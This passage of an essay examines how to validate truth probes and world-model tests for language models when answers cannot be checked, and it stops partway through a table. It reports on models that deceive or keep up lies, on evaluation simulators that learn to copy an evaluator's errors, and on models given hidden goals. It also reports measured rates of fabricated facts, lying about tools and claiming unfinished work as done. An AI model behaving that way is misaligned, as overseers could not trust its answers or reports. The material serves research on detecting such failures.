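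Defenders of internal signals can reply that many errors come with low confidence, which is why even simple token probabilities detected wrong answers to trivia questions fairly well. If the model's confidence is also well calibrated, evaluators can use it to estimate the overall error rate without labels. If confidence averages 0.92 across 1,000 claims, about 80 should be false, even if nobody knows which ones. But evaluators have to establish the calibration on claims with known answers, and it may not hold for other kinds of claim.

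A model's uncertainty is also a poor indicator of whether it is repeating a popular misconception. One of the methods in PARALLAX measures how much a model's activations vary when it answers the same question several times. On TruthfulQA, this method scored 0.27, so it ranked errors as more reliable than correct answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to myths that the model repeats confidently. TruthfulQA is designed to elicit such myths, so the result reveals little about how common they are elsewhere.

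Uncertainty therefore probably reveals errors about obscure facts more often than errors a model has learned from its training text. If most published stories about second shops come from owners who succeeded, a model could be confident that the bakery will break even within 18 months and be wrong. Training a probe to catch that kind of error would require examples of confident business advice already labelled as right or wrong.

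## Why can a probe not be validated where answers cannot be checked?

The lack of labelled business advice makes it hard to test a probe as well as to train one. Suppose a probe gives the advice to open a second shop a score of 0.3. To find out what that score is worth, a researcher would have to collect many similar pieces of advice, establish which were right, and compare the results with the probe's scores. The argument that nobody can do this for much of what models write goes as follows:

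1. Validating a detector means comparing its output with ground truth.
2. Ground truth exists only for checkable claims.
3. Trusting the detector on other claims therefore means assuming that its scores relate to truth in the same way there.

A critic could dispute either premise, or accept both and reply that the assumption is a safe one.

### Can anything replace labels?

Consistency is one possible substitute for ground truth. If a model gives conflicting answers to two wordings of the same yes-or-no question, we know without an answer key that exactly one of them is wrong. So if the answers conflict on a share d of the questions, at least d/2 of all the answers are wrong. But when two answers agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, so the error rate could be as high as 1 − d/2. For example, if the answers conflict on 10 percent of the questions, the error rate is between 5 and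 95 percent.

Consistency tests have the same weakness, since a probe that tracked popular opinion would pass most of them. They are more useful for finding out what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that asking a model the same question in several wordings is often enough for this, but may fail when the model is keeping up a lie, which is when a lie detector would be most useful.

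Researchers could also settle for labels that nobody can verify. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that reported accuracy was about 5.7 percentage points higher with non-verifiable ground truth than with clear and verifiable ground truth. Other differences between the studies may explain part of this correlation, but it suggests that weak labels can make a detector look better than it is.

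Even when a model's statement contradicts a well-known fact, researchers may not be able to tell whether the model is lying. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. A prompt telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be training or testing a lie detector on a wrong label.

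### Can later outcomes supply the labels?

Some claims become checkable with time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody knowingly observed it until September 1846, when Johann Galle found it with a telescope about one degree from the calculated position.

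An auditor can use the same approach by storing a model's forecasts with their activations and labelling them once the outcomes are known. This would test a probe on real forecasts and make some previously uncheckable claims checkable. But the company may have replaced the model by the time the labels arrive. The first labels will also come from short-term forecasts, which may be easier than long-term ones.

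Outcomes are also known only for the choice someone made, so they can't show whether the bakery owner was right to sign instead of waiting. Claims with no agreed standard have no accuracy to measure, so any estimate of accuracy should exclude them.

### Is the assumption a safe one?

This argument does not rule out every instrument that people use on cases nobody has checked. Someone who tests a mercury thermometer in ice water and boiling water can also trust its readings in between, because physicists know why mercury expands steadily and can compare it with thermometers that work on other principles.

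The theory behind truth probes is much weaker, and Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation of the signal applies less clearly where the training text had no settled answer. Probes trained on one subject have also had mixed results when tested on another, even when both subjects had known answers.

A good validation score also does not show which probe will transfer, as Jayabahu found in the game with allies and rivals. Across 14 variants of the prompt, probes retrained for each variant had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Finding out which approach to trust required labelled conversations with rivals.

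### How wide is the uncertainty?

Suppose a share s of a model's claims is checkable and a share a of those is correct. Let u be the unknown share of correct claims among the rest. The model's overall accuracy is then

A = s·a + (1 − s)·u

If s is the share of claims that can be checked and a is the accuracy on those claims, the accuracy on the rest, u, could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall accuracy, A, therefore lies between s·a and s·a + (1 − s). For example, if 40 percent of the claims can be checked and 90 percent of those are correct, overall accuracy is between 36 and 96 percent.

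This range is 1 − s wide, or 60 percentage points, whatever the value of a. Checking more claims of the same kind hardly narrows it. With a random sample of 400 checkable claims, the sampling error in a is about 3 points either way, which widens the range by only about 1 point at each end. A sample of 40,000 would remove most of that extra width, but the range would still be about 60 points wide.

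The same reasoning applies to a probe's performance. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 400 are checkable and 40 of those are false. A probe with 72 percent recall catches about 29 of the 40. It also flags 60 of the 600 uncheckable claims. If those 60 are the only false claims among the 600, the probe has caught 89 of 100 errors. If those 60 are all true and the other 540 are false, it has caught 29 of 580. Its overall recall could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 89 percent.

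Assumptions about the uncheckable claims can narrow the range. The table uses the same values as before, s = 0.4 and a = 0.9.

| Assumption about the uncheckable claims | Overall accuracy | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36 to 96% | None needed |
| They are no more accurate than the checkable ones | 36 to 90% | Accuracy that falls steadily as checks become more expensive |
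| At least half of them are correct | 66 to 96% | Outcomes or expert checks for claims that represent the rest |
| Their accuracy is within 10 points of the checkable ones | 84 to 96% | Small gaps in many subjects where new checks became possible |
| They are exactly as accurate as the checkable ones | 90% | Evidence that errors are equally common whether or not anyone can check |

Anyone who quotes a benchmark score as a model's general accuracy relies on the last assumption, that the model is as accurate on uncheckable claims as on checkable ones. It may be less accurate on uncheckable claims, because developers can correct a model directly only where they can tell whether its answer is right. That possibility lowers the highest plausible estimate of the model's general accuracy, but an auditor needs evidence about the uncheckable claims themselves to raise the lowest.

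Experts can provide some of that evidence. If they check enough additional claims to raise s from 0.4 to 0.6, the range shrinks from 60 points to 40 without any further assumption. They could also compare the new results with the old ones to see how large the gap is. However, even the experts could not check the remaining claims, so a small gap so far does not guarantee a small gap for the rest.

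### What do labelling errors add?

The calculation so far assumes that every label on a checkable claim is right. The annotator that Obeso and colleagues used caught 80.6 percent of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged items. Suppose such an annotator labels 1,000 claims, 100 of which are false. It would flag about 81 of the false claims and 142 of the 900 true ones, so the error rate would appear to be about 22 percent instead of 10 percent.

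With recall r, false positive rate f and a true error rate π, the apparent error rate is

q = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.223 − 0.158)/(0.806 − 0.158), or about 10 percent. The formula requires r to be larger than f, which means the annotator must flag false claims more often than true ones.

The formula also requires the annotator's r and f for the claims in question. Obeso and colleagues measured them on reworded Wikipedia passages, and the rates may differ for legal or business advice. Suppose recall (r) stays the same but f is unknown. An apparent error rate of 22.3 percent then means a true rate of about 17 percent if f is 10 percent, but about half a percent if f is 22 percent. If f is 25 percent, the formula gives a negative number, which shows only that at least one of the rates is wrong.

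This uncertainty carries over to the estimate of the model's overall accuracy. If f could be anywhere from 10 to 22 percent, accuracy on the checkable claims could be anywhere from 83 to 99.5 percent. The range for all claims then widens from 36–96 percent to 33–99.8 percent. Measuring r and f in a new subject requires a set of claims from that subject with better labels than the annotator's.

An auditor who uses the probe itself as the annotator still needs labels for the uncheckable claims, because the formula depends on the probe's recall and false positive rate on those claims. Suppose the probe flags 20 percent of them. If its recall is 72 percent and its false positive rate is 10 percent, as measured on checkable claims, the formula gives an error rate of 16 percent. If the false positive rate is 15 percent instead, the formula gives 9 percent, and the auditor cannot tell which figure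 is right without those labels.

Labelling errors can also make a good probe look bad. A perfect probe would flag exactly the 100 false claims in the example. But the annotator labelled 223 claims as false, and the probe would flag only 81 of those, so its recall would appear to be 36 percent and its AUROC 0.67. A probe that reproduced all the annotator's labels, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score.

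### What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

That last possibility is part of the more general problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it believes about facts hidden from the people asking. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described it in 2021, and Friedl and colleagues define it formally.

In one example from Friedl and colleagues, developers train a system to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. The system could learn to report whether the code works, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would conclude. Every label in the training data is right, so both approaches give the same answers on that data. They differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, where the first reports the flaw and the second approves the code. Friedl and colleagues call the second an evaluation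 simulator.

Their main result, from June 2026, is that training on correct feedback can't rule out an evaluation simulator. It rests on several assumptions:

- The developers and the system describe the world with the same set of variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
- An evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make some in at least one other situation.
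- As far as the developers know, training could produce any system that answers optimally in all the training situations.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The same behaviour is optimal for both goals in training, because the evaluator is always right there. A system that always tries to give the evaluator's answer would therefore pass training perfectly and then repeat the evaluator's mistakes in new situations.

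The theorem shows that this can happen but does not establish how often it will. Real training methods may favour some solutions over others, and an honest system might be simpler to learn than one that also models a human engineer. But the last assumption concerns what the developers know, so even if training did favour honesty, they would need grounds for believing that it does.

A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the system can learn to predict these mistakes, then, under some further technical conditions, every system that answers optimally is an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect. Obeso and colleagues' annotator makes at least one kind of predictable mistake. It labels true details as hallucinated when a web search can't confirm them. A probe trained on enough of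 these labels could learn to flag details for being obscure.

The theorems concern systems trained through feedback on their behaviour, whereas a probe reads the activations of an existing model. Friedl and colleagues mention interpretability methods as a possible source of better feedback. But a probe is also trained on a checker's labels. If a model's activations contain information about both whether a claim is true and whether a careful checker would accept it, labels from cases where the checker was right can't show which of the two the probe detects.

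### Does training on easy cases carry over to hard ones?

One reply is that this ambiguity may matter little in practice. Pretrained models already know a great deal, and a few easy examples may be enough to draw that knowledge out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on science questions, general-knowledge trivia and mathematics problems. They trained models on easy questions, such as those for third-graders, and tested them on hard ones, such as those for college students. Their measure was

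(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The result is the gain in accuracy from training on easy questions as a share of the gain from training on hard questions, with accuracy always measured on the hard questions. If a model gets 50 percent right without training, 58 percent after training on easy questions and 60 percent after training on hard questions, the gains are 8 and 10 points, and the result is 80 percent.

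The results were usually between 70 and 100 percent, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One training method was a linear classifier on the model's activations, which is very similar to a truth probe. Easy data could work better than hard data when the hard questions had more labelling errors, but Hase and colleagues warn that performance may begin to decline when the gap in difficulty is large enough.

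Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of thousands of models and divided each dataset into ten levels. They trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training carried over less well as the gap between levels grew, and sometimes left a model worse than it had been before training. In an earlier experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), models trained only on easy chess puzzles did about as well on hard ones as untrained models, or slightly worse.

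The studies partly disagree because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, whereas Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures are only weakly related to difficulty for models. A question that is hard for people may be fairly ordinary for a model, which could explain some of the earlier success. Human difficulty matters more for validating a probe, because people or their tools supply the labels. Kordi and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models rather than probes, so their results are less direct evidence against probes.

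But scoring all these experiments required correct answers to the hard questions. They therefore show how well training carries over from questions that are easy to label to questions that are harder to label. Some physicist already knows the answer to a college physics question, but nobody knows yet whether a second shop will break even, or when. Success on exam questions makes it more plausible that training carries over to such forecasts, but it can't measure how well.

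### Can researchers build models with known false answers?

Researchers can also give a model hidden beliefs or goals and then test whether a detector finds them. Because they already know the hidden belief or goal in these "model organisms", they can label an answer as deceptive without guessing. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods, and it uses models with hidden goals as one of two main tests of how well the probes generalise.

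Testing a probe on lies that researchers trained into a model can show that the probe is bad. If it misses those lies, there is little reason to trust it to catch lies that nobody trained in. Success is harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Such a model may be responding to the name as trained, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A probe that works on it might be detecting a learned habit that models with their own reasons to deceive wouldn't have.

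Researchers can also label a model's lies by reading its written reasoning, but this method labels a deceptive reply as honest if the model never wrote down its intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that, with such labels, researchers could not distinguish a general deception detector from one that catches only deception put into words. In *Telling FIBS*, only 5.5 percent of the examples contain written reasoning, so most of the labels must come from another source.

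These tests mostly concern honesty. To test a probe for accuracy, researchers would need a model that sincerely believes something false, like the one Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F. If a probe rated that claim as false, it would be good evidence that the probe detects more than belief. But the researchers would know the right answer only because they had chosen a fact that anyone can look up. A belief planted with thousands of artificial documents may also be represented differently inside the model from one it learned from ordinary text.

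### Would separating facts from reports solve the problem?

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose changing how a model learns. Ordinary training text mixes facts with people's claims. Their design, called the Scientist AI, would convert every piece of training data into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proven statements and the output of computations would count as facts. Almost everything else would count as a communication act, which records who made a particular claim and when.

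Suppose a newspaper reports that a bakery's second shop broke even within a year. The training data would include only that the newspaper reported it. A component called the Explainer would have to add the statement "The second shop broke even within a year" as a separate variable with an unknown truth value. The system would learn to assign this statement a probability that fits the report and the rest of the data, such as the shop's measured sales. A user could later ask whether the shop broke even instead of asking what a newspaper would write.

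This addresses the ambiguity because truth and reported opinion would no longer share a label. The training objective also rewards probabilities that best explain the data, rather than answers an evaluator approves of. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become the main explanations because a single fact can account for many separate reports. For example, a compound's toxicity can explain hospital records, laboratory results and warnings in several languages.

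It is an open question whether this would work for subjects with few verified facts, where the plain statements would have to keep their intended meaning even though the training data consist almost entirely of reports. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test and acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues also say their results apply to systems of this type.

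Some of the proposed tests check whether paraphrases and translations of a statement receive the same probability. A system that merely repeated popular opinion could pass these tests. Another test compares the probability of a plain statement with the probability that someone would assert it. That would show whether the system treats the two differently, but not whether its probability for the plain statement is right.

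The proposal also would not help validate a probe on a model in use today. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the training data must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it, and the system they describe does not start from an existing language model. The system is meant to give an honest estimate based on the available data, but that estimate can still be wrong. If the data contain few records of second shops that failed, the system should report more uncertainty about the bakery owner's plan, but it could not recover the missing records.

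## Can a model's picture of the world be tested as a whole?

Probes and answer keys score claims one at a time, so they can test only claims that have labels. Testing the world model behind the claims might also tell us something about the unlabeled ones. If a model's answers about rents, customers and loans all come from one internal picture of how small businesses work, a flaw in that picture should also affect some claims that people can check. A sound picture would be some reason to trust the claims that nobody can check. Similarly, a driver who finds her way around unexpected roadblocks all over a city probably knows the map, and we would trust her directions to a street we have never visited.

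Much of the research on this idea builds on Vafa, Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They study worlds simple enough to write down completely as a finite automaton, a list of states with rules for which actions each state allows and where each action leads. Board games and street maps both fit this description.

### Two tests on a road with four streets

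An imaginary town has one straight road with five intersections, numbered 0 to 4 from west to east. A taxi starts at intersection 0, and each move takes it to the next intersection east or west. The state is the taxi's current intersection. Every move is legal except going west from 0 or east from 4.

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without keeping track of where it is on the map. Suppose a model learns from lists of a taxi's legal moves along a straight road, such as "east, east, west", and never sees a map. If it allows both directions everywhere, it ignores the taxi's position but is wrong only at the two ends of the road. On a road with 1,000 blocks, it would be right at 999 of the 1,001 intersections. Vafa and colleagues make this point with a version of Connect Four. On a grid 1,000 rows high, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move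 in more than 99 percent of positions.

They therefore look at longer continuations. Their compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. "East" and "east, east, west" both end at intersection 1, so a model should allow the same continuations after each. If it rejects "west, west" after the first history but accepts it after the second, it has failed to treat the two histories as ending in the same place.

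The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. "East" ends at intersection 1 and "east, east" at intersection 2. Both directions are legal from either intersection, so a single move can't distinguish them. The sequence "west, west" can, because it is legal from 2 but runs off the road from 1. Recall is the share of such distinguishing continuations that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real.

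A model needs to pass both tests. The model that allows both directions everywhere has a perfect compression score, because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is 0. A model that treated every history as a new place could have high distinction recall but a poor compression score.

### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to Manhattan, using the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes in three ways and trained a model from scratch on each set, giving it only the start, the destination and the turns. Since a language model gives every turn some probability, they counted the model as allowing a turn only if it gave that turn a probability above 1 percent.

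The models did very well on ordinary measures, but the automaton tests gave a different result. On the ordinary measures, between 96 and 99 percent of the models' routes were valid, and 97 percent of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
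| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could read the taxi's position from the activations more than 90 percent of the time, even in models that failed both tests. A good probe score for the current state is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the map is coherent.

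To see what the models had learned, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes implied. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A few errors in an otherwise correct map would not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

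The incoherence also had practical consequences. Replacing 1 percent of the turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model from 99 to 69 percent, and replacing 10 percent reduced it to 8 percent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74 percent of the time when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

A low distinction score does not always mean that a model has the wrong map. A model trained only on shortest paths tends to give legal detours a probability below 1 percent, so the test can mistake an inefficient turn for one the model has ruled out as illegal. But the models often failed to find a valid route after being sent off course, which suggests that the low scores also reflect errors in their maps.

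Vafa and colleagues also tested existing language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state in these puzzles is the set of seating arrangements that the clues leave open. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21. This means that when two lists of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually accepted different further clues after each list. The paper's text reports that no model exceeded 40 percent on this measure, although its table gives 53 percent for Qwen 1.5 (110B). All of these models are now several generations old.

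### Chess against an opponent that looks for errors

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid a probability cut-off by looking only at the move a model picks. They call a model sound if it never picks an illegal move after any legal sequence. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so they built opponents to search for one. The most effective opponent plays White and always makes the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

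None of the 24 small chess models trained for the study was sound. The models with the most training data picked legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time in ordinary test games. But even one of the most robust models, trained on 16 million human games, could be forced into an illegal move. The most effective opponent did this in just under 40 percent of games that started from openings in the model's training data, and in 86 percent of games that started with 30 random legal moves per player. The model's good record therefore came partly from staying in familiar positions.

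Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from each model's last layer. If a model relied on that board to choose its moves, an opponent that confused the probe should also have caused illegal moves. But this opponent was weak at forcing them, and sometimes did worse than one that played the model's own preferred moves. When it did force an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the board the probe read (81 to 98 percent of the time for the models with the largest training sets). The activations contained a good picture of the board, but the models apparently made little use of it when choosing moves.

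Earlier studies of Othello-playing models reported that the board states probes read from the models do influence their moves. Balogh and Jelasity used only the last layer and one model architecture, so a board representation in an earlier layer might still influence the moves.

A probe may also pick up which moves tend to occur together rather than the state. One control is to train the same network on sequences with the moves scrambled. If a probe reads the supposed state almost as well from that network, the score is weak evidence of a world model.

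An auditor without access to activations can ask a model to write out the state. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the moves of real chess games and asked for the resulting board. They then played random sequences of four legal moves on the model's board and measured how many were also legal on the true one. Counting correct squares would be misleading, because a board that lacks only a king is more than 98 percent correct but makes no sense as a chess position.

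The share fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves of a game to 0.015 after 50. If each of the four moves had the same chance of being legal, that chance would have fallen from about 88 percent to 35 percent. GPT-4o's own next move was still almost always legal, so, as in Manhattan, the model got next steps right despite having a poor picture of the whole. Formatting mistakes may explain part of the decline, and newer models may do much better.

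### Worlds built for testing

Chess and street maps have an undisputed true state, but in many other tests the verdict depends on what counts as true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is wrong when judged against the passage but right when judged against the real world. They argue that every such test assumes a reference world, a view of it that the model receives, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources.

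The same team's benchmark, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), specifies all three. It has 839 questions about small grid worlds with rooms, fires and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about the logs of an agent working on a Linux computer. A program can compute the true answers to the grid and chess questions from the state of the grid or board. For the Linux logs, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from records of changed files and judged whether they were answerable, so those labels depend partly on a model.

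The table shows error rates for questions about information in plain view, questions about cause and effect, and questions where the right answer may be that nobody can tell. All three models used extended reasoning.

| Model | Grid: in view | Grid: cause and effect | Grid: can't tell | Linux: in view | Linux: cause and effect | Linux: can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 23.1% |
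| o3 | 0.3% | 26.0% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 4.7% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 25.2% | 3.4% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 39.4% |

These results make it hard to justify testing one internal picture and trusting the rest. When information was missing, GPT-5.5 almost never made errors in the grids but answered nearly a quarter of the questions about the Linux logs wrongly. It made more errors about cause and effect in the grids than in the logs. This is partly because the grid questions often require predicting what will happen, while the log questions ask what caused something that already happened. Even so, an auditor who had tested the model in only one of the two worlds would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

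Extended reasoning did not reliably improve the models' predictions. For Claude Opus 4.6, it raised the error rate on cause and effect in the grids from 20.1 to 25.2 percent. The models also tended to rely on written notices over what they could observe. In one fire level, Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning turned off had an error rate of 42.0 percent when an accurate notice board was present, compared with 28.4 percent when there was no board.

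The advice to open a second shop also depends on a prediction about cause and effect. But nobody can write a program that computes a bakery's true future, so no environment of this kind can include both her question and its real answer.

### Checking consistency without a rule book

The automaton tests require a complete set of rules rather than a list of correct answers, and that is a stronger requirement. For most subjects, an auditor can only create situations that should get the same answer, or different answers, and check whether the model's answers match or differ as expected.

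*Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) tests a model's picture of the world with everyday questions about travel, health, money and logistics. A model should give the same range of answers when the wording changes but the purpose does not, and a different range when the purpose changes. These requirements resemble the compression and distinction tests. Kunievsky and Evans reworded each question by having GPT-4o-mini translate it through two other languages and back into English, then check that the meaning had not changed. Each task had 3 purposes, 50 wordings per purpose and 50 answers per wording, or 7,500 answers.

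They then split the variance of the answers into three shares:

purpose + wording + remaining uncertainty = 1

Suppose an auditor asks a model how many months a second bakery needs to break even at a rent of $3,000 and at $6,000, using two wordings for each. The average answers are 12 and 14 months for the lower rent, and 22 and 24 for the higher one. The averages for the two rents are therefore 13 and 23, which gives a variance of 25. The wordings add a variance of 1. If repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 4, the total is 30, of which about 83 percent comes from the rent, 3 percent from the wording and 13 percent from differences between repeated answers.

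One of their tasks shows why stable answers are not enough. They asked how many trucks someone needs to move 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. Rewording the question accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the variance in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers, but the number of boxes hardly affected them either. The 70-billion-parameter version responded clearly to the number of boxes, though it was also more sensitive to wording. Across five open models, larger ones generally responded more to purpose, but the improvement was uneven and often modest.

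Another check is whether a model changes its answer when a sentence is negated. If it completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome", it should complete "The capital of Italy is not" with something else. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers only 28.9 to 62.6 percent of the time, and repeated them more often when they were confident of the original answer. A repeated answer must be wrong in one of the two sentences, but a model that handles negation badly may still be reliable on ordinary questions.

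Accurate models can also fail such checks. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped logic questions into 350 families of equivalent wordings. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6 percent of the families, but on only half of those with nested negations. Asking it to reason step by step did not change the overall figure.

The wording of a question alone can make a model's answers inconsistent. A question such as "Is it not correct that...?" may encourage a model to agree with the person asking. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore pairs "Is it true that...?" with "Is it false that...?" when testing inferences about words such as "likely".

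The rules of probability allow similar checks on a model's estimates. If a model gives a 60 percent chance that the bakery will break even within 18 months and a 55 percent chance that it won't, the two add up to 115 percent instead of 100. Whatever the right probability is, at least one of these estimates is off by 7.5 points or more. The chance of breaking even within 12 months also can't exceed the chance of doing so within 18.

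Some open-ended advice has parts that must follow exact rules. In a cash forecast for the bakery, for instance, each month's closing balance must equal the opening balance plus receipts minus payments. An auditor can check this without seeing the owner's accounts, but the check won't show whether the forecast receipts are realistic.

### A consistent model can be wrong

Suppose the town from the first example extends its road by a fifth street after the model's training data ends. The model's map of the old road is still coherent, because it treats different histories that lead to the same intersection alike and distinguishes between all the intersections. Comparing the model's answers with one another would not reveal that the map is out of date.

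The same can happen with the bakery. A model might predict break-even after 13 months at the lower rent and 23 at the higher one, give matching probabilities, and hardly vary with the wording. If the real figures were 33 and 43 months, adding 20 months to every prediction would correct the error without changing any of the three variances, so the right and wrong answers would get the same test result.

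Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge this limit with the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020, which gives coherent but outdated answers about 2023. In the first version of their paper, they counted such consistency as evidence of a unified world model. The version published in 2026, *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, claims only that the test measures whether a model recognises what a user wants.

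Consistency tests have only a small effect on the estimate of overall accuracy. In the earlier example, where 40 percent of claims were checkable, overall accuracy was between 36 and 96 percent. If the uncheckable claims are all answers to yes-or-no questions, and two wordings produce conflicting answers to 10 percent of the questions, the range narrows to between 39 and 93 percent. Consistency tests can therefore lower the maximum possible accuracy by exposing errors, but a perfect score leaves the range unchanged.

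## Can a sample of real use replace a chosen set of test questions?

Researchers wrote or selected the questions in nearly all the tests of probes and world models described so far, and users often ask for something else. An auditor could avoid this mismatch by drawing test questions at random from real conversations. OpenAI has done this on a large scale, though to count misbehaviour, such as hateful replies and lies about tools, rather than factual errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the company's method, called deployment simulation.

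### Replaying conversations with a new model

Suppose a company is about to replace an old model with a new one. The method has five steps:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the company isn't yet tracking.
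4. Give an automated grader a fixed instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often each one occurs.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

If the bakery owner had discussed her plans with the old model, the new model would read her messages and the old model's earlier replies, then write its own answer to her next question. The simulation stops there, so it can't show how she would respond to that answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

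Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine concern the model's own conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

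The researchers registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the method and revised the forecasts in April, after the release but before they looked at the real rates. They reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's usual safety tests include "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on cases where the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). The sample is small, and all 13 cases concern disallowed content such as extremism or hate, because the challenging prompts cover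 nothing else. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7.

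A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two thirds of the time. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore most useful for rates that change substantially, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will.

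The table shows the six categories most closely related to whether users can believe what the model writes. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | Information stated as true although the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Uncertain or incomplete information stated as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
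| Misrepresented work | A claim to have done the task without doing it | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | Misstated or invented results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
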